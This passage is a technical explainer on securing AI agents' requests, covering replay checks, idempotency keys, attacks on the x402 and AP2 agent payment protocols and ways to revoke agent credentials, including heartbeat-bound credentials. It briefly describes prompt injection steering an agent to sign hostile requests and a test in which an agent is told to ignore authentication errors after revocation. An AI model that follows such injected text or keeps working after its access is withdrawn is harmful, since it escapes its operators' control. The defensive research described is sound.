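A restart causes a similar problem if the cache exists only in memory. The cache is erased, and every captured request that hasn't expired works again. The service could keep the cache on disk or, with the 30-second clock tolerance above, reject every request dated earlier than 30 seconds after the restart. It needs the extra 30 seconds because it may have accepted requests from agents with fast clocks just before it went down. Requests from honest agents would fail for about half a minute, and the agents would then have to sign them again.

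DPoP's service-chosen nonces make recovery quicker. After a restart, the service can refuse all its old nonces, which makes every proof captured before then useless. Honest agents receive a new nonce in the error reply and try again, so Fett and colleagues call the situation self-correcting.

The service also needs a rule for when the cache is unreachable. Meunier and Major say that a verifier should not then treat a valid signature as evidence that it has prevented replay. A payments service should refuse refunds until it can reach the cache again, while a site serving public pages could reasonably keep accepting requests.

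### Retries that look like attacks

Networks lose replies as well as requests. If the payments service refunds the $85 but its confirmation never reaches the runtime, the runtime cannot determine whether the refund happened, so it retries the request.

If the runtime sends exactly the same request, the service rejects it because the nonce is repeated, as it would reject the accomplice's copy. The agent may then tell the customer that the refund failed when the money is already on its way. If the runtime signs a new request with a new nonce, as Fett and colleagues recommend for retries, the request passes every replay check and the customer gets $170.

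An idempotency key prevents the second payment. It is an identifier for the intended operation, and it stays the same across retries while the nonce changes:

1. Before the first attempt, the runtime creates an idempotency key for the kettle refund and saves it.
2. It includes that key in every attempt, each with a new nonce and signature.
3. After the replay checks, the service looks up the idempotency key among those this agent has used.
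4. If the key is new, the service records it with a hash of the order number and amount, pays the refund and saves the result. The record of the key and the record of the payment must succeed or fail together, or a crash between them could lead to a second payment or none.
5. If the key is already there and the details match, the service returns the saved result without paying again. If the details differ, it reports an error.

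The signature has to cover the idempotency key. Otherwise, an accomplice who found a gap in the replay check could change the key and get a second refund. If the key is signed, a copied request that gets past one region's nonce cache still won't produce a second payment, provided all regions share a payments database. Sending the copy might still reveal the saved result, so the nonce is still needed.

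Services usually need to keep idempotency keys for longer than nonces. The signature on the first attempt may expire after five minutes, but an agent that loses its connection overnight could retry the refund in the morning. If the service has deleted the key by then, it will pay the refund twice.

AI agents add a further difficulty because the model itself may decide to retry. After a timeout, it might issue what looks like a new tool call, and a runtime that creates a new key for each call would treat it as a separate refund. It is safer for the runtime to derive the key from something stable, such as the complaint number and the item returned. The order number alone would not be specific enough, since the customer might later return another item from the same order.

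### New requests from a thief or a steered agent

A replay check stops an attacker who has only a copy of an old request. An attacker who has stolen the refund agent's private key and token can sign a new request for a different order, with the current time, a new nonce and a new idempotency key, and it will pass every check. He can also sign any challenge the service sends.

An attacker on the agent's host can sign new requests for as long as they have access to the agent's key. If the service accepts a bearer token without a signed request, an attacker needs only a copy of the token. An attacker who has stolen the issuer's signing key can create a token bound to their own key and then sign whatever the service requires.

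Prompt injection works without a stolen credential, because the agent's own runtime signs the request that the hostile text prompted. The runtime also gives that request an unused nonce, so it passes the replay check too.

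## Replay failures in agent payment protocols

Replay is harder to prevent when one system takes the payment and another delivers the goods. In x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase launched in May 2025, a blockchain moves the money and a web server delivers what the agent buys. The blockchain accepts each payment only once, but the server may deliver several times for the same payment if it doesn't keep its own record of payments. AP2, Google's protocol for agents that shop, relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy. Its first version did not require anyone to check whether an agent had already used a mandate.

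### How an agent pays with x402

Suppose a courier sells tracking reports for one cent each, and the parcel checker needs the report for order 4471. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The parcel checker asks the courier's server for the report. The server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, the currency, its account and the blockchain to use.
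2. The agent's runtime signs an authorization to pay one cent and sends the request again with the authorization attached.
3. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks x402 payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator checks the signature, recipient, amount, expiry time and balance.
4. The server prepares the report.
5. The facilitator submits the payment. The blockchain transfers the money and records the authorization's nonce, so nobody can use it for a second transfer. This step is called settlement.
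6. The server sends the report.

x402 has reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions worth over $40 million in total, an average of roughly 27 cents each. Settlement is effectively irreversible, with no card company to reverse a disputed charge.

### One payment and two grants

In step 3, the facilitator checks the payment but doesn't reserve it. If a server delivers as soon as that check succeeds, two copies of one request can both get through:

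| Time | Courier's server | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | Receives the request; the facilitator finds the payment valid | Nonce unused |
| 10:00:00.1 | Receives a copy; the facilitator finds the same payment valid again | Nonce unused |
| 10:00:00.3 | Sends the report in reply to both requests | Nonce unused |
| 10:00:02.0 | Requests settlement for the first | Transfers one cent and records the nonce |
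| 10:00:02.1 | Requests settlement for the second | Rejects the transfer |

The courier has supplied two reports for one cent. The blockchain correctly rejected the duplicate payment, but only after the server had delivered the second report. A dishonest buyer could send the duplicate on purpose, or an honest agent's software could send it as an automatic retry.

Two 2026 papers report tests of this failure. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) audited three software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers use to build a service, and tested four public services on a test network, where the money has no value. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited Coinbase's four official SDKs and tested its facilitator with real payments to a merchant the researchers ran.

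| Researchers | System | Copies of one payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Their own server, with no record of used payments | 50 | 50 grants |
| Li and colleagues | The same server, with a record | 50 | No duplicate grants |
| Li and colleagues | A third-party Python SDK | 50 | 50 grants |
| Li and colleagues | A third-party Rust SDK that settles in the background | 50 | 50 grants |
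| Li and colleagues | The same Rust SDK, set to wait for settlement | 50 | 1 grant |
| Li and colleagues | One public service on the test network | 1,000 | 248 grants and one settlement, in the strongest round |
| Ling and colleagues | Coinbase's facilitator, with real payments | 20 in each of 50 rounds | Two grants for one payment in 6% of rounds |

Li and colleagues' figure of 248 is their maximum, not a typical rate, and 6% of 50 rounds is only three. The results also depend heavily on when each server delivers. Still, both groups got duplicate deliveries from running services.

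Waiting for settlement helps but may not be enough. Ling and colleagues cite a developer who reported that four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of settlement. The server therefore needs its own record of claimed payments. Before it delivers anything, it should claim the payment in one atomic step, as it would a nonce, and keep that claim for at least as long as it would accept the authorization. If a buyer's software retries because the reply was lost, an idempotency key lets the server return the saved report.

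To find these losses, merchants have to compare deliveries with payments. The extra deliveries appear only in the web server's logs, if the server keeps logs. They can't be found on the blockchain, where Ling and colleagues found no duplicate nonces and a settlement failure rate of about 0.02%.

A cache can also let one payment grant access several times without any replay. Li and colleagues put nginx, a widely used web server, in front of a paid service with caching turned on. After one paid request, nginx gave the stored reply to all 1,000 unpaid requests that followed. When the service marked its replies as private and not to be stored, none of the 1,000 unpaid requests succeeded. None of the three SDKs added that marking automatically.

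### A payment for one resource spent on another

Suppose the courier also sells delivery photos for one cent. An x402 authorization specifies the courier and the amount but not the item. Someone could therefore sign a payment for the tracking report and attach it to a request for the photo. The signature is valid and the amount is correct, so a server that checks only those two things will send the photo.

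This substitution worked in all 100 rounds that Ling and colleagues ran against a merchant of their own. None of Coinbase's four official SDKs had a sound check against it:

- The TypeScript and Python versions compared the payment network and type but not the resource.
- The Java version compared the requested path with a field that the signature didn't cover, so a buyer could change that field.
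- The Go version left the check to the facilitator, which doesn't know what the buyer requested.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in all three SDKs they examined. On one public service, they used a payment for one resource to get three others.

The merchant still receives the right price, which limits the direct loss. However, a buyer might use a payment for a public item to get past a stock limit or access rule on another item at the same price. Equal prices are common. Ling and colleagues found groups of equally priced resources on 331 of 868 hosts in a registry of 24,875 paid resources. These hosts might be exposed, but the study's count doesn't show how many would accept a substituted payment.

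They propose adding a hash of the whole request to the signature:

| Signed field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | The shop's wallet | Same |
| Recipient | The courier's wallet | Same |
| Amount | $0.01 | Same |
| Validity | 10:00:00 to 10:01:00 | Same |
| Nonce | `0x7c1e...a4` | Same |
| Hash of the request | Not signed | Hash of `GET`, `https://courier.example/reports/4471` and the empty body |

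When a request arrives, the server hashes its type, address and body and compares the result with the signed hash. A request for the photo has a different address, so the hashes don't match and the server refuses it. Nobody can replace the signed hash without the payer's key. Li and colleagues suggest signing an identifier for the resource. This would work for the tracking report but could miss a change to an order that the agent sends in the body.

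Adding the field isn't simple, because the token contract, the blockchain program that transfers the money, checks a signature over a fixed list of fields and would reject a payment whose signature covered an extra one. The contract accepts any unused nonce, so one workaround is to compute the nonce from the request hash and a random value. The runtime would send the random value with the request so that the server could repeat the calculation. Ling and colleagues did not test the request hash as a defence, so there is no measurement of how well it works in practice.

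The hash also leaves several problems unsolved:

- An exact copy of the request has the same hash, so the server still has to record used payments.
- A dishonest buyer can sign a new payment for the photo. The courier must still check whether that buyer may have it.
- If hostile text leads the agent to order the wrong report, the runtime will sign the hash of that order.
- The hash does not make a server wait for settlement before it delivers.

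In the design by Li and colleagues, the two repairs depend on each other. The server claims each pair of payment and resource, so without a signed link between them, a buyer could use the same payment for the report and again for the photo.

### Faults in the x402 specification and in its software

Ling and colleagues attribute a fault to the specification if every compliant program will have it, and to the SDK or a company's deployment if a compliant program could avoid it. By that test, substitution is a specification fault and duplicate delivery is an implementation fault. The second judgement is a little lenient, because the specification doesn't require facilitators to settle each payment only once.

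| Fault | Where it lies | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A payment doesn't name what it is for | Specification | Sign a hash of the request |
| Anyone who holds an authorization can submit it | Specification | Sign the identity of the permitted submitter |
| A spending cap has no nonce for each charge | Specification | Reserve the whole cap before starting work |
| A server accepts one payment twice | Implementation, though the specification allows it | Claim the payment before delivering |
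| A server delivers before settlement | Implementation | Deliver only after settlement succeeds |
| A cache gives away paid replies | Implementation | Forbid caches to store them |

The second fault can make a buyer pay and receive nothing. On a public test service, Li and colleagues showed that someone who sees a payment authorization can submit it before the facilitator does. The payment goes through, but the server then rejects the buyer's genuine request as a replay because the blockchain has already recorded its nonce. The standard behind these transfers warns of this risk and recommends a version that only the recipient can submit, but x402's main payment scheme requires the version that anyone can submit.

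Spending caps are for services whose price depends on use, such as an AI model that charges by the amount of text. The buyer signs a maximum, and the merchant charges against it. Ling and colleagues reused one such authorization for repeated calls in all ten of their trials. If each call costs one cent, someone who captures a one-dollar authorization could make up to 99 further calls at the payer's expense.

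Merchants can also lose money on these caps. The same researchers sent 50 simultaneous requests to an AI service run by Thirdweb, a software company, with an allowance of one cent. The service answered all 50, worth about 4.7 cents, but only four payments settled, for about a tenth of a cent. Each request passed because the allowance looked unspent when the service checked it. Few merchants are exposed, since only 39 resources in the registry used spending caps.

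Faults in facilitators affect many merchants at once. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues reported tests of 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of the x402 transactions they observed. Each facilitator broke at least one of eight security rules, with 49 violations in total. The researchers obtained service without proper payment through two facilitators, one of which accepted a payment that had already succeeded. They rated ten others as high risk without completing the attack, partly to avoid harming real merchants.

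### Changes to x402

Ling and colleagues reported the problems they found to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Li and colleagues also reported several of theirs to Coinbase, including the lack of a link between a payment and the resource it pays for. Neither group describes a reply.

In March 2026, the x402 project added a cache that detects repeated payments on the Solana blockchain for 120 seconds. This is only a partial repair, because the cache is held in memory, so a restart would erase it, and it doesn't cover Base, the blockchain that carries about 54% of x402 transactions.

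The July study by Wang and colleagues got a clearer response. The affected companies, including Coinbase, acknowledged the findings and adopted some repairs. The operator of a facilitator that allowed replay was still working on a fix. Version 2 of x402 lets merchants run their own code at set points in a payment, but it doesn't define a way to undo work when settlement fails, so merchants have to build that themselves.

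### What an AP2 mandate authorizes

AP2 can work with ordinary payment methods such as cards. Suppose Helen Marsh wants a purchasing agent to buy one replacement lamp for at most $60 while she is away. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how this works in version 0.2:

1. Marsh approves open mandates that set out her limits and contain the agent's public key. She does this on a trusted screen that no AI model controls.
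2. The agent finds a lamp for $52, and the merchant signs the details of the checkout.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout and refer back to Marsh's open mandates.
4. The merchant checks the purchase mandate. A credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment credential for this checkout.
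5. The payment processor completes the payment, and Marsh's agent gets receipts for the purchase and the payment.

If Marsh is present, she approves the final purchase herself.

AP2's checkout hash links the payment mandate to a specific checkout, a link that x402 lacks. If someone attaches the mandate to a different checkout, the hashes won't match. But a second copy for the same checkout will match, so a verifier still needs to check whether it has already accepted the mandate.

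### A runtime check for AP2

In February 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues pointed out in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* that version 0.1 had signatures and expiry times but no rule that a verifier accept each mandate only once. It also left each deployment to check that a mandate had reached the right merchant. A company could therefore follow the specification fully and still accept a replay.

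The researchers, who work at eBay, designed a gateway that sits between agents and merchants. For each request, it:

1. checks the mandate's signature and age;
2. hashes the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, and compares the result with a hash in the signed mandate;
3. records the mandate's nonce in one atomic step, or rejects the request if the nonce is already there;
4. forwards the request to the merchant.

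In simulations with a mock merchant, the gateway stopped every attack tested, while a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. A partial version that recorded nonces but didn't compare context hashes stopped repeats in the same context, but not mandates sent to another one. A version that compared context hashes but didn't record nonces did the reverse.

As in Kodathala's tests, the perfect score follows largely from the rules, because a working nonce list always rejects a nonce it contains. The speed is more informative. At 10,000 transactions a second, the checks took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, mostly for the signature. The nonce list peaked at about 12 megabytes in the ten-second runs. A full 60-second window at the same rate would need about 72 megabytes, which is still small.

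Lan and colleagues say companies could add the gateway without changing AP2's mandate format. That seems optimistic, since the gateway needs a nonce and a context hash inside each signed mandate. They also acknowledge that the gateway can't stop a valid purchase that hostile text has led an agent to make.

### Replay in AP2 version 0.2

Google released version 0.2 of the specification on 28 April 2026, adding defences against replay and the mode that lets an agent buy while its user is away. The February criticism therefore applies to the older version.

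In August, Aviv and colleagues published a systematic analysis of the new protocol. They divided a transaction into five phases, compared five ways of deploying the protocol and listed 48 threats. They then scored each threat out of ten, assuming the company had added no defences of its own. Eight threats scored at least 7, the threshold for high severity, in at least one kind of deployment. Eight outside raters assessed a sample of 25 threats, and their ratings gave the same severity level in 111 of 120 cases.

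Mandate replay scored 6.3 with a single purchasing agent and 6.7 with several, both in the medium range. The score is higher with several agents because they can use one authorization at the same time. Suppose two agents that share a key each find a $52 lamp under Marsh's open mandate. They sign separate closed mandates for separate checkouts. Each purchase is under $60, but she asked for only one lamp. Checking for reused closed mandates won't catch this, so the verifiers also have to count what agents have already bought under the open mandate.

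Most of the high-severity threats come from how companies build and connect their agents, not from the signatures. In one demonstration, misleading product terms and other faults led a user who wanted a $50 camera to authorize $80. Aviv and colleagues ran their demonstrations on a system they built, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often real services would be vulnerable.

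One high-severity threat is a downgrade to version 0.1, which can bring the old replay problem back. If an agent doesn't strictly check which version a merchant supports, an attacker who interferes with that lookup can cause the downgrade. The signatures remain valid, but the transaction loses the replay defences that version 0.2 added. The fault is in the agent's software, and the fix is to require an exact match with the expected version and cancel the purchase otherwise.

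## Ways to withdraw an agent's credentials

Replay checks reject copies of old requests, but a thief who has the refund agent's credential can keep sending new ones until services stop accepting it. The time from the compromise until no verifier accepts the credential is the exposure window. It has four parts:

exposure window = detection + decision + propagation + remaining acceptance

Suppose a thief copies a newly issued one-hour token from the refund agent at 14:00:

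| Part | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A fraud alert reaches the shop at 14:25 | 25 minutes |
| Decision | The shop decides at 14:35 to revoke the token | 10 minutes |
| Propagation | The issuer records the revocation and makes it available by 14:36 | 1 minute |
| Remaining acceptance | The payments service relies on an answer it stored earlier until 14:41 | 5 minutes |

At two calls a second, the thief can make 4,920 calls in the 41-minute window, 4,200 of them before the shop has decided anything.

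The method of revocation affects only the last two parts. If the thief renews the token just before 14:35, a service that accepts it for the full hour allows another 7,200 calls, while one that accepts it for only 40 seconds allows 80. The totals, including calls made before the decision, are 11,400 and 4,280, so making the last two parts 90 times shorter prevents only about 60% of the calls. Faster revocation helps most when the shop also notices the theft quickly.

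### Short expiry

The simplest method is to issue short-lived tokens and stop renewing them when access should end. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes access tokens of this kind, which a program renews with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it sends only to the issuer. When the issuer revokes the refresh token, the refund agent's current access token still works until it expires, but the agent can't get another. With five-minute tokens, access ends within five minutes of revocation, plus any allowance for clock error.

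If 1,000 agents use tokens that expire after five minutes, the issuer handles about three renewals a second. Services do no extra work because they already check the expiry time. If the issuer goes down, services continue to accept current tokens, but agents can't renew them and all lose access within five minutes. Shorter lifetimes give a thief less time to use a stolen token but make issuer outages more disruptive.

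The standard revocation request is less useful after a theft than its name suggests. Its main purpose is to clean up when someone logs out or uninstalls an application, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that it is not in general a defence against token theft. It has several limits in an emergency:

- The sender must include the token itself, and the issuer must have issued that token to the sender. A security team that knows about a theft but has no copy of the token can't use this request.
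- The issuer also reports success for an invalid token, so a responder who pastes in a damaged copy gets the same reply as one who revoked the real token.
- Issuers must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they also revoke access tokens.

### Asking the issuer at each use

Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, specifies a way for a service to ask the issuer whether a token is still good:

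1. The payments service sends the refund agent's token to the issuer. It also proves its own identity, so that outsiders can't use the issuer to test guessed tokens.
2. The issuer checks whether the token has expired and whether anyone has revoked it.
3. The issuer replies that the token is active or inactive. For an inactive token, it should not give the reason.
4. The payments service allows or refuses the refund.

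If the service checks a token's status before every call, revocation takes effect at the next call. However, 1,000 agents that each make two calls a second create 2,000 lookups a second, and each call has to wait for a reply. If the service stores each answer for 60 seconds, the load falls to about 17 lookups a second, but a revoked token can keep working for up to a minute. Richer allows this but notes that stored answers are less current.

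Introspection can also detect tokens forged with the issuer's stolen signing key, if the issuer checks each token against its record of those it issued. Short expiry does not protect against these forgeries, because the forger sets the expiry time.

### Published status lists

A status list lets a service check whether tokens have been revoked without asking the issuer about each one. Each token contains the address of a list and a position in it. The issuer signs and publishes the list, and the service downloads a copy and looks up the value at that position. With one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression.

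*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines the OAuth version of a status list, which the IETF had approved and was editing for publication in November 2026. A service downloads the list once per caching period, however many calls it receives. If the issuer publishes a new list every minute and services keep their copies for five minutes, a token can keep working for up to six minutes after it is revoked.

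A service that can't reach the issuer can keep using its last copy of the list for a while. A field in the list gives the maximum caching time, after which the service should fetch a new copy. An IETF reviewer questioned the word "should" because it leaves unclear whether fetching a new copy is essential or merely desirable. A forged token can also pass this check, because the thief can give it the list position of a token that is still valid.

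### Pushed revocation events

The issuer can also notify services as soon as it revokes a credential. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends signed security events to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events that let the recipient reduce access for "human or robotic users", among others. Both specifications are final, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for events about revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance with security rules.

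For the stolen refund token, the sequence would be:

1. The shop's login service records the revocation and signs an event.
2. It sends the event to each receiver, or holds it until the receiver asks for new events.
3. The receiver checks the signature, stores the event and acknowledges it.
4. The receiver tells the gateways it serves to refuse the agent.

Each revocation requires only one message per receiver. Delivery may take seconds, but it has no fixed upper limit. If the event never arrives, the payments service has no sign of a problem, because it also receives no events on an ordinary day. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, found that gateways could go on accepting an agent even after a receiver had acknowledged and stored the event.

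*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) covers an earlier step, in which a security team tells an issuer that an account is unsafe. The team's software sends the user's identifier, so it doesn't need copies of the tokens. The issuer must then revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new login before it issues more. Invalidating access tokens is only recommended, because a service may accept a self-contained token without contacting the issuer. The issuer's success reply means revocation has begun. A later CAEP event can confirm that it has finished, but support for this is optional.

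This design suits people better than agents. A request that identifies Helen Marsh could log her out everywhere and stop every agent that acts for her, including those the thief never compromised. An agent that works overnight would then have to wait for her to log in again. Parecki also warns that anyone able to send these requests could lock users out, and recommends that the credential used to send them permit nothing else. The IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026) page lists the draft as expired.

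The table compares the methods for 1,000 agents that each use one token at one service and make two calls a second:

| Method | Delay after the issuer revokes | Load on the issuer | If the service can't reach the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | Up to 5 minutes | About 3 renewals a second | It accepts tokens until they expire |
| Introspection at every call | One lookup | 2,000 lookups a second | It has no answer and must choose |
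| Introspection with answers stored for 60 seconds | Up to 60 seconds | About 17 lookups a second | It can use stored answers for up to 60 seconds, then must choose |
| Status list, published every minute and stored for five | Up to 6 minutes | One download every five minutes | It can use its copy for up to five minutes, then must choose |
| Pushed events | Usually short, but without a limit | One message per revocation | It accepts tokens until they expire, unless it has another check |

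A company can combine these methods. For example, pushing revocation events and using five-minute tokens usually stops an agent quickly and still limits the damage if an event is lost.

### Failing open or closed

When a service can't check whether a token is still valid, it can fail open, accepting the token if its other checks pass, or fail closed, refusing it. In a ten-minute outage, the 1,000 agents would send 1.2 million calls. Failing open would let the thief keep making calls, but failing closed would also block every honest agent.

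An attacker can cause an outage deliberately. If the payments service fails open, accepting tokens when it can't reach the issuer, a thief who can block that connection can keep using a revoked token until it expires. If the service fails closed, rejecting tokens it can't check, the same attack stops the shop's refunds. The choice depends on which result would be worse.

Liu and colleagues do not recommend one policy for every system. They suggest that workflows with serious consequences pause new calls until gateways confirm a revocation, check with the issuer before each call, or end the affected branches of the task. For the shop, it makes sense to treat actions differently:

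- The payments service should refuse refunds, because a customer can wait ten minutes but a refund to a thief may be hard to recover.
- The shipping service could let agents read parcel records for a few more minutes if it had recently confirmed their tokens.
- Neither service should accept a token it has never checked, since a thief may have forged it.

The grace period needs a fixed limit. Without one, a service that loses its connection on Friday evening could accept a revoked agent all weekend if the agent's token lasts that long.

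### How much to revoke

Revoking too little leaves the thief with access, and revoking too much stops work that has nothing to do with the theft:

| What the shop revokes | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Requests that use that token | The same agent or thief, with another token |
| One agent | All its tokens and its ability to get more | Sub-agents that already have tokens |
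| One credential type | Every credential of that type for the chosen user or organisation | Other types of credential that the thief has |
| An agent and all its descendants | The agent and the sub-agents that the issuer knows about | Descendants at other companies, if the issuer can't see them |

If several agents share a credential, the shop can't revoke it for only one of them.

GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* describes controls introduced in August 2026 that let administrators choose which type of credential to remove, such as personal access tokens, SSH keys (which developers use to log in to servers) or tokens issued to applications. The earlier emergency control removed all of a user's credentials at once. Administrators can apply the new controls to one user, an organisation or a whole enterprise, through the website or from their own software. GitHub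 records each action in an audit log and emails the affected users.

Revoking only one kind of credential suits a leak that exposed only that kind. If malware on a developer's machine collected only personal access tokens, the company can delete those tokens and leave its SSH keys working. This is riskier when investigators aren't sure what the malware took, because an agent may have both an access token and an SSH key for the same code.

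Revoking an agent's descendants is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose the refund agent and a delivery agent have each authorised the parcel checker, and the shop withdraws the refund agent's grant to it. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes two possible errors. A system that revokes everything below the withdrawn grant also stops the parcel checker's work for the delivery agent. A system that searches only within the shop would fail to revoke an agent at a courier company whose authority came only through the refund agent.

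Their rule is to revoke an agent only if every path of authority to it used the withdrawn grant. If *G* is the network of grants, *e* is the withdrawn grant and reach(*G*) is the set of agents with a path from a trusted starting point, the system should revoke:

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

The parcel checker still has a path through the delivery agent, so it stays active. If the shop withdraws both grants together, no path remains and the parcel checker must stop. A system that calculates each withdrawal separately and adds up the results would leave it active, because neither withdrawal alone cuts it off. In tests on random networks, this method wrongly left some agents active in about 21% of cases.

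Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from test workflows built with LangGraph, software for connecting agents. The rule was exact in every case. Revoking everything below the grant wrongly stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where another parent still authorised it. Revoking only within one organisation missed at least one agent in all 880 cases that crossed a boundary. The researchers designed these workflows, so the rates don't show how often the errors occur in practice. VERA also assumes that verifiers have already received the revocation.

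The rule is right for an ordinary change of duties. After a compromise, the shop may have good reason to stop the parcel checker too, because the refund agent could have passed it hostile text. A valid grant from the delivery agent would not make the checker's current instructions safe.

### Tokens already exchanged for others

A token exchange gives the refund agent's helper its own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. An issuer may revoke the new token when it revokes the old one, but the standard doesn't generally require it to.

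Suppose the parcel checker gets a five-minute token through an exchange at 14:34, and the issuer revokes the refund agent's token at 14:36. The parcel checker can continue until 14:39. If the exchange also produced a refresh token, the delay is much longer, because the parcel checker can renew its own access after the original token is revoked. Jones and colleagues allow refresh tokens for agents that need access after the original credential has ended, for example when the user is no longer present.

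A thief can exploit the same gap if the issuer doesn't check which program requests an exchange. Anyone with a stolen token can then exchange it for others before the shop notices. To stop the new tokens too, the issuer must record which token each one came from and revoke the stolen token along with all those derived from it. In a chain of signed grants, a service can get the same effect by checking every grant for revocation, not just the last.

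Revocation also doesn't cancel work that a service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has placed a message in a queue and reserved something with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end, but a remote worker can still read the message and complete the reservation because it doesn't need the revoked token.

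### Heartbeats from a parent agent

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a way to stop sub-agents even when services can't contact the issuer. The parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and its sub-agents can act only while they have a recent one. The operator stops the sub-agents by stopping the parent, whereas most of the methods above depend on news of the revocation reaching the service.

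In the shop, the refund agent is the parent and the parcel checker its child. The system derives their keys from the refund agent's main private key:

```
heartbeat key  = derive(parent's main key, "heartbeat")
derivation key = derive(parent's main key, "children")
child's key    = derive(derivation key, child's identifier)
binding        = hash(parent's heartbeat public key, child's identifier)
```

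The parcel checker receives its own key and a credential that contains the binding. The shipping service stores the refund agent's heartbeat public key in advance. The protocol then works as follows:

1. Every Δh seconds, the refund agent works out the number of the current period, called an epoch, by dividing the time by Δh and rounding down. It hashes this number with its heartbeat public key and signs the hash with its heartbeat private key. It sends the result to its children.
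2. When the parcel checker contacts the shipping service, the service sends it a random challenge.
3. The parcel checker signs the challenge, the epoch number and the heartbeat signature together. It sends this proof with its credential.
4. The service checks that the epoch is no more than W_max / Δh periods old, where W_max is the maximum age in seconds.
5. It verifies the heartbeat signature with the stored public key.
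6. It recomputes the binding, to confirm that the heartbeat came from this child's parent.
7. It verifies the parcel checker's signature on the challenge.

The service must also verify the issuer's signature on the credential, which Deochake's printed procedure leaves to ordinary token checks. Without this verification, anyone who had seen a heartbeat could invent a child, create a key for it and pass every step of the procedure.

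After the parent stops, its children can continue for a limited time W_z:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

The last term, ε, is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. Suppose heartbeats come every 10 seconds, the maximum age is 30 seconds and the clocks agree. The refund agent signs a heartbeat at 14:00:00, and the shop stops the agent immediately afterwards. The service accepts that heartbeat during the epoch in which the agent signed it and the next three, and rejects it from 14:00:40. If the service's clock could be a second slow, the limit is 41 seconds.

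The procedure above checks only the immediate parent, so it would not stop a grandchild whose parent was still running. To stop it, the service has to check a heartbeat at every level, and Deochake notes that the number of signatures therefore grows with the depth of the hierarchy.

### Tests of the heartbeat design

Deochake tested the design with agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and performed software tasks in an isolated environment:

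| Test | Without heartbeats | With heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the parent of five working agents | 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds, with almost an hour left on their tokens | 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds, then none |
| Tell an agent to ignore authentication errors after revocation | 20 successful calls, with only filters on the model's input and output | No successful calls in 10 attempts |
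| Stop the root of a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents | Not tested | All 48 others lost access within 16 seconds |
| Steal a child's key and heartbeat, then revoke the parent | Access would last up to an hour | The thief lost access after 13.2 seconds |

The limit in the first and third tests was 20 seconds. The second result follows from the design, because a service rejects an old heartbeat whatever the model does. In a separate timing test with a three-level hierarchy, the grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds, just over the 8-second limit.

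Heartbeats added only 0.71% to the total time for five representative tasks, or about 6.5 milliseconds per tool call. Each heartbeat is 168 bytes, so 1,000 children use about 17 kilobytes a second at the 10-second interval.

The headline result is a 90-fold shorter window than with OAuth. This compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token that nobody revokes. Against other choices, the advantage is much smaller:

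| Alternative | Longest acceptance after the decision | Compared with 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3,600 seconds | 90 times as long |
| Five-minute token | 300 seconds | 7.5 times as long |
| Introspection with answers stored for 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 1.5 times as long |
| Introspection at every call | One lookup | Much shorter |

Deochake lists a revocation delay of 15 to 60 minutes for introspection, but that is the lifetime of a typical token. A revoked token keeps working that long only if the service doesn't check it with the issuer, stores the issuer's answer for that long, or accepts the token when it can't reach the issuer. The advantage of the heartbeat design is that its limit on the delay still holds when the service can't reach the issuer.

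The design gets that advantage by failing closed, so honest agents also lose access if a network fault stops heartbeats from arriving for 40 seconds. Deochake considers this unacceptable for critical work. Losing an occasional heartbeat matters less. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts.

Signing three extra heartbeats in advance reduced that to 0.01%. Deochake lists this as a measure that doesn't weaken safety, but a child that holds three future heartbeats could continue for another 30 seconds after its parent stops. The shop could prevent this by replacing the heartbeat key, but the services would need to be notified of the change, and the design is meant to work without such messages.

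Deochake also suggests giving tokens a 24-hour lifetime, since the heartbeat limits their use. That is safe only if every service checks heartbeats. A service that ignored the new fields would accept a stolen bearer token until it expired.

### What the heartbeat design depends on

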